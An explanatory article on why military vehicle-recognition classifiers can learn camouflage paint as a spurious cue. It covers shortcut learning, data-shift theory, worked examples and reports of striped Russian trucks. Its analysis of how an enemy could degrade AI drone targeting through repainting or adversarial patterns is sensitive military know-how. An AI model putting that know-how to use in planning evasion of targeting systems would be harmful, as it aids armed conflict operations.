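# Camouflage as a spurious feature in automated vehicle recognition: why classifiers fail when an enemy changes its patterns, and how to detect the reliance

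## Vehicle recognition, camouflage and kinds of data shift

Automated vehicle recognition is the use of software to identify the type of vehicle in an image, for instance to tell a T-72 tank from a BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle. Armed forces want it because cameras on vehicles and drones produce more footage than people can watch. Current systems mostly learn from labelled examples. If the T-72s in the examples have one paint scheme and the BMP-1s another, the software can learn to tell the paint schemes apart and make little use of the vehicles' shapes. It will score well in tests as long as the enemy keeps the same paint schemes, but after a repaint it can give wrong answers with high confidence.

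### From labelled images to a named vehicle

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of vehicle types. Developers train it on images that people have labelled by type. A computer runs each image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct type would score a little higher next time. This procedure does not specify which part of the image should raise the score.

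The trained classifier gives a new image one score per vehicle type, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1. It predicts the type with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. Confidence is only relative to the other types on the list, so the classifier still assigns a type to a vehicle in paint that appeared in no training image, and its confidence can be high.

Military training sets are often small. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 public images for each of 18 vehicle types and used 16 per type for training. They tested versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned internet images and can pick the best-fitting name for a picture without further training. The largest version named 88.5% of the test images correctly. A smaller version's accuracy rose from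 55.6% to 88.0% after the researchers trained its final layer on their own images. With only 16 training images per type, a single paint scheme can easily appear in most of a type's images by chance.

Operational footage is harder to classify than public photographs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied one of the CLIP models to 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine, sorted into broad classes such as military truck and self-propelled artillery. Accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of the videos and 45% on the third. The researchers link this spread to video quality. They also list camouflage among the conditions that can reduce such models' performance, but these three figures do not isolate its effect.

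A classifier only names a vehicle's type, while a detector also locates the vehicle in the image. A detector takes a full scene and returns a set of boxes, each with a type and a confidence. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well they find objects with how well they name them. A box counts only if it overlaps enough with one drawn by a human annotator. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, and the best scored close to 30. Because the researchers had merged all vehicles, civilian and military, into one class, that score measures how well the detectors found vehicles, not how well they could tell a T-62 from a T-72. New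 paint could make a detector miss a vehicle or misidentify its type.

### Three things called camouflage

Camouflage takes at least three forms, which affect a recognition system differently. Camouflage patterns are the colours and markings on a vehicle's surface. Repainting changes the pattern but not the hull, turret or wheels. Nets, branches and other coverings hide the shape itself. Multi-spectral materials, such as special paints and fabrics, also work beyond visible light. They reduce the heat a vehicle gives off or alter its radar signature, which matters most when the sensor is a thermal camera or a radar. A modern net may combine all three by breaking up the outline, carrying a printed pattern and masking heat.

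Coverings mainly remove evidence. Van Woerden and colleagues measured this kind of loss by laying grey masks over their test images, from no coverage to full coverage in steps of 5%. At around 80% coverage, vertical bars lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, while fine streaks imitating rain lowered it by 60.2. Such a test does not measure how a classifier would respond to a repaint, because a grey mask only hides the vehicle, whereas paint can make it resemble another type. If a classifier has learned to associate sand-coloured blotches with one type of truck, the same blotches on a tank are positive evidence for the wrong answer.

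Pattern and shape are harder to separate in an image than on the vehicle itself. Many military patterns are designed to break up outlines, so new paint can make a vehicle's shape harder to see even when the shape hasn't changed. From here on, "shape" means the vehicle's actual geometry, not how well a given image reveals it.

### What makes paint a spurious feature

Let Y be a vehicle's type, S its shape and C its camouflage pattern. Then P(Y|C) is the probability of each type given the pattern, and P(Y|S) is the probability of each type given the shape.

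A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is. Relying on one is called shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers one that fits repainting well. It splits the input into core features, whose distribution within each class is the same in training and in later use, and spurious features, whose distribution within each class changes. For vehicles, P(S|Y), the distribution of shapes within each vehicle type, stays the same because a repainted T-72 keeps its shape. P(C|Y), the distribution of camouflage patterns within each type, can change because the vehicles' owner chooses the patterns.

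The enemy therefore controls P(C|Y) directly, and P(Y|C) follows from it by Bayes' rule:

P(Y|C) = P(C|Y) × P(Y) / P(C)

If the frequency of a pattern on each vehicle type changes, the probability of each type given that pattern, P(Y|C), generally changes too, unless repainting reduces the pattern's frequency by the same proportion on every type. P(Y|S) does not include C, so repainting does not change it.

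### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift and concept shift are standard terms for two ways data can change between training and use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same evidence now points to a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the pure form of concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) held fixed. An enemy with equal numbers of green tanks and tan trucks could produce this pure form by swapping their colors. Green and tan would be as common as before, but the tan vehicles would now be tanks.

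Which term applies to a repaint depends on what counts as X. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that X can be the raw input or the representation a model has learned from it, so more than one choice is legitimate. There are three choices of X to consider.

If the model relies on paint, its input X is in effect the camouflage C. P(Y|C) has changed, so this is concept shift, and the relationship between C and Y that the model learned from the training images no longer holds.

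If X is the whole image, including both shape S and paint C, the repaint changes the distribution of inputs, because shapes now appear with patterns they were rarely paired with before. But if shape alone determines the vehicle type, paint adds nothing once the shape is known, so P(Y|S,C) = P(Y|S) both before and after the repaint, and the change is covariate shift only. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive the general result in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*: when a stable feature fully determines the label, the best possible predictor for the training data remains the best possible however the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

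If a model's internal representation encoded a vehicle's shape and nothing about its paint, X would be S, and repainting the vehicle would cause no data shift. This is an ideal to aim for, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

The result depends on shape determining the vehicle's type. It usually does at close range and in good light, but it may not for a small, blurred or half-covered vehicle, or for two similar tanks seen from the front. In those cases, paint carries information that the visible shape lacks, and even an ideal classifier would use it because it helps during training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond the core feature during training but adds none in deployment. Under that definition, a repaint changes P(Y|S,C), so the whole image undergoes concept shift. The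 distance at which a system must work therefore partly determines which kind of shift its builders face.

Even when a vehicle's shape determines its type, a trained model may not behave like the ideal predictor. Puli and colleagues built an artificial task in which one input always gave the correct label and another, much larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time. They trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the second input agreed only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing, because it relied too heavily on the second input. The task is far simpler than recognising vehicles, but it shows that calling a repaint "only covariate shift" doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier will handle it.

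### Patterns that no training image contained

An enemy can also invent a new pattern instead of rearranging those in the training data, as with the striped trucks that Russian forces have fielded. An image with such paint may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. For a model that relies on paint, there is then no good way to say whether P(Y|C) has changed. Chen and Xia show that a conditional probability has no determined value for inputs that never occur, so the usual definition of concept shift fails wherever training data and new data do not overlap. The classifier will still output a type, but which type depends on how the model happens to extend what it learned, for instance on which familiar pattern the new one resembles.

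Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction under other names in *OoD-Bench*. Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both training and use but goes with different labels in each. Diversity shift occurs when a feature appears in only one of them. Their example of correlation shift uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, with colour closely linked to the label in training and the link reversed in testing. Swapped paint schemes are a correlation shift, and a new scheme is a diversity shift. When Ye and colleagues compared training methods meant to improve performance on shifted data, most beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds. A method that handles swapped schemes therefore needs to be tested separately on new ones.

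Researchers use these terms loosely, and "concept drift" in particular is often broader than concept shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies it to any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y), including covariate shift. *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, by Basci, Greco and colleagues, follows this usage for image classifiers, calling a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual" or "data drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) adds that some authors use "concept shift" only for abrupt changes. The distinction matters when buying a monitoring tool, because a product sold as detecting concept drift may monitor only the inputs. In the case of the swapped green and tan paint, a count of colours would show no change.

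### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about this kind of failure concerns tanks. In a version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. It did very well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy weather.

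The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of tellings and found no primary source for any of them. They differ on the decade, the army, the place and the cue the network learned, which may be clouds, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story most likely began with Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, who recalled attending a talk on tank recognition in the 1960s and remarking that the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that it was doing this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall ran the early project that best fits the story. They processed their aerial photographs in a way that removed overall brightness, and by Kanal's account the project worked well enough for the Army to classify the results.

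Branwen accepts that such faults occur. In one documented case, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's team trained a classifier on 54 classes of insects. Student workers had photographed the specimens in alcohol one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was using the bubbles to tell the classes apart and ignoring the insects. But Branwen thinks the danger is overstated for modern networks, partly because developers now even out brightness, vary colours during training and start from networks already trained on large and diverse image collections.

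That argument is strong against a cue as crude as overall brightness, but weaker as a general reassurance. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Shaya used MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicle types, blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern pretrained network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The background is therefore often enough to identify the vehicle type, though this doesn't show that a network given the full image depends on it. A second experiment comes closer to showing that. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya trained networks in two plain scenes and tested them in three cluttered ones. Networks that used the full image scored 22.8%, while networks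 that used only the vehicle scored 30.8%, so the background lowered accuracy in new surroundings. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. With the vehicle blanked out, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 4 to 6 points higher than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

These results concern background in radar images rather than paint in camera images. They show that vehicle recognition can have the fault described in the tank story, but they do not measure how often camouflage causes it. Paint is also harder to isolate than background. Shaya could separate a vehicle from its surroundings with a square mask, but no mask can separate a vehicle from its own paint. Testing whether a classifier depends on the camouflage pattern therefore requires changing the pattern while keeping the vehicle's shape the same.

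## How a camouflage pattern becomes a sign of vehicle type

A classifier can learn to rely on paint only if paint and vehicle type are correlated in its training images. They often are, because of how people collect those images. Ordinary training then tends to make the classifier use this correlation, since it reinforces any feature that predicts the label, and the classifier learns easy features first.

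### How the link enters the training data

Suppose all the training pictures of the T-72 show it in green at a summer parade, and all those of the T-90 show it in white at a winter exercise. Colour then identifies the type, although nobody intended it. This can also happen when only one army or unit operates a type, or when all the pictures of a type come from one video. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces such links to non-random collection conditions in MSTAR, the radar images that Shaya also used. The MSTAR vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but differences in the height, density and water content of the plants can change how the ground reflects radar, and so can mark a vehicle type.

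The number of independent sources matters more than the number of images. If two paint schemes are equally common and a vehicle type appears in three videos, each with one scheme, the chance that all three have the same scheme is 25%, however many frames the developers extract. With 16 independent photographs, the chance is about 1 in 33,000. In a set of 18 types with three such videos each, four or five types would, on average, appear in only one scheme each.

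Alblas and colleagues found that a CLIP model's internal representations of their vehicle images, taken from three Ukrainian videos, grouped largely by video. Images of the same vehicle class did not consistently fall together, whereas photographs of dogs grouped by breed. The researchers suspect that the monotonous surroundings of military vehicles have created spurious correlations. Anything that differs between videos, including paint, is easy to read from such a representation, though the result doesn't show that the model used paint.

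Colour can also be consistently tied to vehicle type in a dataset. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, trained separate networks on the shape, texture and colour of objects, combined their outputs and measured how much each contributed. On iLab-20M, a set of vehicle images, shape contributed most for boats, but colour distinguished the military vehicles, which were always green. That cue separates military vehicles from buses and vans but would not separate two green tanks, though a difference in shade or pattern might.

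Manufacturing also adds regularity. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* notes that printed camouflage repeats at intervals set by the printing template. Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher quoted there, warns that AI learns recurring features and that overly uniform camouflage tends to make classification easier. Saab sells camouflage, so it has an interest in making this point, but the mechanism is plausible. If one template appears mainly on one vehicle type, a classifier can learn to identify that type by the template's pattern.

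A pattern can also become linked to vehicle type when the training data lacks examples of it on some types. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) gathered ordinary photographs of 15 military vehicle types but found camouflaged examples of only seven, and examples with multi-spectral camouflage of only four. The camouflage consisted of foliage, nets and special materials, but a rare paint scheme poses the same problem. Adding the few available pictures of the scheme to a training set would tie it to the vehicle types they show.

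Shaya measured the effect of such a gap for viewing angle. When the nearest training images for every vehicle type were 45 degrees from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had training images at the test angle, accuracy on the types without them fell to 9.0%, and the network mistook most images of those types for the types it had seen at that angle. If paint has a similar effect, adding a new scheme for some types could make the classifier worse on the others. Nobody appears to have tested this.

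### Why ordinary tests miss the link

The data that developers hold back for testing usually contains the same spurious correlations as the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model relying on a spurious feature therefore keeps its high score throughout development. In Shaya's radar experiments, with the vehicle blanked out, a network named the vehicle type correctly in 75.6% of held-back images from the scenes it had trained on, but in only 6.9% of images from new scenes.

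A more accurate classifier can rely more heavily on the wrong cue. Li and colleagues used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to measure how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed to every MSTAR decision. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and the network with the largest background share had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

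### Why training favours an easy cue

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for each image equals −ln p, where p is the score the model gives the correct type. If the model gives an image of a T-72 a score of 0.5 for "T-72", the loss is 0.69, and if the score is 0.95, the loss is 0.05. The loss depends only on p, so a paint feature lowers it as much as a turret feature does if both raise p by the same amount.

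They are rarely equally easy to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares the tendency to learn the easier feature to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, which holds that speakers generally put as little effort as possible into communicating. It adds that how easy a feature is to learn depends on the model's architecture and training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that networks readily learn the features that vary most across the raw data, often colour or background. It used images of handwritten digits in two groups, and 90% of the digits in each group shared a colour. Summarising each image with two numbers preserved most of the colour information.

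Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a mathematical account for a simplified network. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that breaks training into separate directions, each with its own learning speed. After training time t, the fraction of the original error left in direction i is

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, sets the speed. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time its error has fallen to 1%, the slower direction still has 63% of its error left. Lim and colleagues show that directions pointing towards large clusters of similar training images have large eigenvalues. If most tanks in the training set are green, the green tanks form a large cluster and the tan tanks a small one.

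Longer training does not necessarily remove the imbalance. For the same simplified network, trained with a squared-error loss on clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the training images, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose green tanks make up 47.5% of the images and tan tanks 2.5%, with m = 1. If v is also 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13. If v is only 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. Variation between pictures of similar vehicles, for instance in angle and distance, therefore strengthens the pull of the majority.

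Earlier work, including that of Puli and colleagues, had attributed shortcut reliance to a different property of training, its tendency to produce a wide margin between classes. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts can still dominate when the margin is controlled, so this tendency cannot be the only cause. They also observed the pattern in a ResNet-18, a common image network. One of their datasets closely resembles the repainting problem. In it, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs had dark coats, so coat colour correlated with the label even though the animal's form determined it. Across their real-image datasets, shortcut features were less predictive than the true ones but more readily available to the network.

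Training on vehicle images shows some of the same timing. Li and colleagues tracked one network's training on MSTAR and found that the share of its output attributed to the background rose early. They conclude that the network relied more on differences in the background at first.

A network can rely too heavily on an easily extracted feature even when another feature is more reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features and made one more available by giving it a much larger scale. The smaller feature was right 90% of the time and the larger one 85%, yet networks relied on the larger feature more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models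 were relatively unbiased in this experiment, though the linear model of Puli and colleagues shows that they can also be biased.

Hermann and colleagues then tried pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours each gave a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew larger, and favoured a large enough circle even when the square predicted the label better. Paint covers most of a vehicle's visible surface, while the details that distinguish two similar tanks, such as wheel spacing or the outline of a hatch, may cover few pixels, so judged by size, paint should be highly available. The comparison is indirect, because paint changes appearance with light and viewing angle and the circle did not.

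### Whether image networks prefer texture to shape

Before 2025, many researchers believed that image networks were naturally prone to this sort of error because they favoured texture over shape. The main evidence came from tests that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the surface of a clock. Convolutional networks, which analyse images through small local filters, mostly answered by texture after training on the ImageNet photo collection, whereas people mostly answered by shape. Such a preference for texture would make networks rely on a vehicle's camouflage paint by default.

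Recent re-tests have weakened the claim. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise how the original images were made. The added texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background, so it covered more area than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

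Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time. They smoothed away texture, converted images to grey, or cut images into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a part. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each model retained:

| | Without texture | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
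|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Local shape mattered most to the older network, and modern training reduced that dependence considerably. CLIP came closest to people.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a new test. It found that people often disagreed about which texture the old images contained. The usual score is also only a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means only texture, a ResNet-50 scored 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. Large pretrained models, including versions of CLIP, preferred shape.

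*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several transformers, a newer network design, still held the information needed to separate an object from its background after the researchers randomised the textures. This is a different task from naming the object, and the researchers do not conclude that the models never use texture.

So a built-in preference for texture is no longer a good general explanation. However, a model can pass the texture re-tests and still rely on a camouflage pattern. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and their main smoothing filter largely preserves edges. A large camouflage blotch with a sharp border might survive that filter, and a network could use the border as a local shape cue.

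The training images also affect which features a model relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on different kinds of images and found that models trained on aerial and satellite scenes depended more on texture and colour, and less on local shape, than models trained on everyday photographs. The aerial and satellite scenes showed land types such as fields and housing, so the figures do not transfer directly to vehicles seen from a drone. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make better use of both shape and texture. Selecting a vehicle classifier for accuracy alone could therefore favour one that uses paint, as long as paint predicts the label.

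### How common the cue must be

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied how often an artificial cue accompanied one class. They trained a small network from scratch on photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, after adding a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog images. They repeated this for 17 proportions, from 0% to 100% of the dog images. They then tested on dogs without the square and ships with it.

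As the square became more common among the training dogs, the network soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs. Its accuracy on dogs without the square fell more slowly, and it continued to recognise them until nearly all the training dogs had the square.

Bayes' rule accounts for much of the difference. No ship or automobile had the square in training, so its presence pointed to a dog whether 5% or 95% of the dogs had it. Its absence was much weaker evidence. If half the dogs have the square, its absence halves the odds that an image shows a dog rather than one of the other classes. If 95% have it, the odds fall to one twentieth of what they were, and at 100% they fall to zero.

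The share of vehicles in a given pattern that are T-72s, P(Y|C), is therefore more informative than the share of T-72 images with that pattern, P(C|Y). A pattern on only 10% of the T-72 images can still mislead the classifier if no other vehicle type has it. If an enemy then copies the pattern onto trucks, those trucks are equivalent to the ships with the square.

Pretraining did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, Bacha and George adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and put a red square on the training images of sheep. Without the square, the network often misclassified sheep as cows. A square of fixed colour in a fixed corner is a simpler cue than paint on a moving vehicle, so neither experiment gives a threshold for camouflage.

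### A worked example with paint and shape

A small calculation shows how a classifier can score well, rely on paint and remain confident when the paint changes. An enemy has equal numbers of tanks and trucks. In the training data, 95% of the tanks are green and 95% of the trucks are tan. The images are poor, so a reading of the vehicle's shape gives the right type only 80% of the time. The shape reading is independent of paint given the vehicle type, so it is right equally often for green tanks and tan tanks.

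The best classifier for these data adds up the evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of one type:

- Paint: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94
- Shape: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39

If paint and the shape reading agree, the total is 4.33, which corresponds to odds of 76 to 1, or 98.7% confidence. If they disagree, the total is 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.56 (calculated from unrounded values) in favour of the type the paint indicates, or 82.6% confidence. The classifier therefore always chooses the type the paint indicates, and the shape reading changes only the confidence.

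The classifier correctly identifies 950 of 1,000 vehicles. The other 50 are the green trucks and tan tanks, which form the conflict group because their paint suggests a different vehicle type than their shape does. On this group, the classifier's accuracy is 0% and its mean confidence is 86%. Over all 1,000 vehicles, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, at 95%, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

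Training puts little pressure on the network to improve its use of shape once it has learned paint. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 per image. The best use of shape alone lowers this to 0.500, the best use of paint alone to 0.199, and the best use of both to 0.160. Shape would therefore lower the loss by 0.193 if the network learned it first. If the network had already learned paint, shape would lower the loss by only 0.039, about a fifth as much, and would not raise accuracy at all.

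Now the enemy repaints its vehicles while the classifier stays the same. The enemy can swap the colors, so that 95% of tanks are tan and 95% of trucks are green, or assign green and tan at random.

| Enemy's paint | Classifier's accuracy | Classifier's mean confidence | Accuracy from shape alone | Best accuracy if told of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
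| Random | 50% | 91% | 80% | 80% |
| Swapped | 5% | 86% | 80% | 95% |

After the swap, the classifier is wrong on 950 of 1,000 vehicles. Its confidence across all images still averages 86%. It is 82.6% confident in the 77% of images where the paint and the shape reading now disagree, and 98.7% confident in the 23% where they agree.

The same calculation covers partial repainting. If q is the share of vehicles whose paint still follows the old rule, accuracy equals q, and

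mean confidence = 85.8% + 9.7% × q

Accuracy can fall by ten percentage points while mean confidence falls by about one. More than 80% of the vehicles must still have the camouflage pattern previously associated with their type for the classifier to be more accurate than one that uses only shape.

Someone who knows about the swap can reverse the meaning of the colours and regain 95% accuracy. The swap is concept shift because it changes how likely a vehicle is to be a tank given its colour and shape. If the vehicle is green and looks like a tank in shape, that probability falls from 98.7% to 17%.

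Random paint removes the information that a pattern gives about vehicle type, so even someone who knows about the change can reach only 80% accuracy, by ignoring the paint. It does less damage than a swap to a classifier that nobody updates, but more to one whose developers keep it up to date.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the classifier weighs both cues correctly. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that a real network may give too much weight to an easy cue and rely on paint even when shape is more reliable.

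Image quality also varies, so a real classifier could get some of the conflict group right. If a clear side view lets it read shape correctly 99% of the time, the log-odds for shape are 4.60, enough to outweigh paint. Several images of one vehicle also help, since three independent shape readings that agree give log-odds of 4.16. But consecutive video frames share the same angle and blur, so they add much less than independent readings.

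Paint can also affect how well a classifier recognizes a vehicle's shape. If a new pattern breaks up the outline, accuracy from shape alone would fall below 80%.

The calculation's main limitation is that it cannot predict how a real network would respond to a pattern absent from its training data, because those data give no log-odds for it. Suppose the enemy paints every vehicle in stripes. An ideal classifier would ignore the stripes and identify 80% of vehicles correctly by shape. A real network might do the same, or it might, for example, process stripes as if they were green and call every vehicle a tank, with 50% accuracy and a mean confidence of 91%.

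## What an enemy can change: paint, covering and adversarial patterns

An enemy can repaint or cover a truck without knowing anything about the classifier. To compute an adversarial pattern, which is designed to make a classifier err, the enemy needs the classifier itself or a similar model to practise on.

| Option | What the enemy must know about the model | What changes in the image |
|---|---|---|
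| Repainting, including swapped or random schemes | Nothing | Colours and markings, and sometimes how clearly the outline shows |
| Nets, branches, cages and other added structures | Nothing | The visible shape, and often much of the paint |
| Adversarial pattern on the vehicle | The model, or a similar one | Colours and markings, in a computed arrangement |
| Adversarial overlay on the camera feed | The model, or a similar one (and the enemy needs access to the feed) | Every pixel, by a small amount |

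### Ordinary repainting

An enemy can swap or randomise its paint schemes without knowing whether the opposing classifier relies on paint. It only needs to know which of its own vehicle types usually carry which scheme. If the classifier does rely on paint, its accuracy can fall sharply; otherwise, the enemy has wasted some paint and labour.

In the worked example of green tanks and tan trucks, a swap does more damage than random paint until the developers update the classifier, and less afterwards. The enemy's better choice therefore depends on how quickly the developers react. If they take two weeks, average accuracy over the first eight weeks is the same either way:

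- Swapped: (2 × 5% + 6 × 95%) / 8 = 72.5%
- Random: (2 × 50% + 6 × 80%) / 8 = 72.5%

Swapping the colours does more damage than random paint over a shorter period, but less over a longer one. An enemy could also swap the colours back after each update. But if the developers then trained on equal numbers of images from both periods, paint would no longer predict vehicle type in their data, and accuracy would settle at 80%.

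These strategies rearrange schemes that the classifier has already seen. In 2026 Russian forces began using schemes that probably appeared in no training image.

### The striped trucks in Ukraine

From late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in high-contrast patterns circulated on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the white was painted over black or over the trucks' usual dark green.

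The purpose of the trucks' paint is an inference, since the photographs show only what the trucks looked like. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. A blogger also said the paint was likely meant to counter the US-made Hornet, a drone that uses AI to help it aim in the last phase of its flight. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, thought it almost certain that the paint was meant to complicate drone targeting. The timing fits this explanation, since Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on Russian supply routes.

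The patterns resemble dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's range, speed and heading. According to UNITED24 Media, the outlet Defense Express objected that AI recognition does not depend on the visual measurements that naval gunners used. The history of dazzle is therefore weak evidence about whether the patterns on the trucks can fool AI recognition.

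For the Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty article *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple asked specialists how the paint might work. One was Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* summarizes him as saying that unfamiliar high-contrast designs may reduce a model's accuracy if it has not trained on similar images. Euromaidan Press adds, without directly attributing the point to De Cubber, that Russian vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, which become part of the pattern a model learns.

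Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gave a related explanation, that the paint "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'" (Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, told France 24 that bold patterns can also make an object's true shape, size and direction harder to judge.

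If a classifier had learned to treat dark green as a sign of a Russian truck, misclassifying a striped one would be shortcut learning. But a classifier that relied only on shape could make the same error, because the stripes hid the truck's outline or because the image was unlike those it was trained on. A drop in accuracy on striped trucks would not show which of these caused the errors.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the stripes affect any recognition system. The experts quoted reason from how classifiers learn, and one of the Russian bloggers thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern drones. Marijan said stripes would offer very little protection against a drone relying mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the result would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms,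 how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

The effect also depends on whether the operator watches the drone's video directly. Stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people, so an operator who does should find it more easily. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a human always authorises strikes. But Hornet operators may be confirming or adjusting targets that the drone's software has already picked out. The paint could then protect a truck that the software missed and the operator never looked at. Newdick similarly presumes that the aim is to avoid detection while a drone is searching, not to divert it at the end of an attack.

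Any one pattern probably works for only a short time. Humphreys expects that developers would have to retrain a classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and the cycle would start again. Brave1's spokesperson described such a cycle, with Russian forces "continuously testing new camouflage" and Ukrainian developers adapting. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that it takes days to weeks to develop a response to an attack on an AI system and hours to distribute the new software. Developers can start this work only after someone notices the problem.

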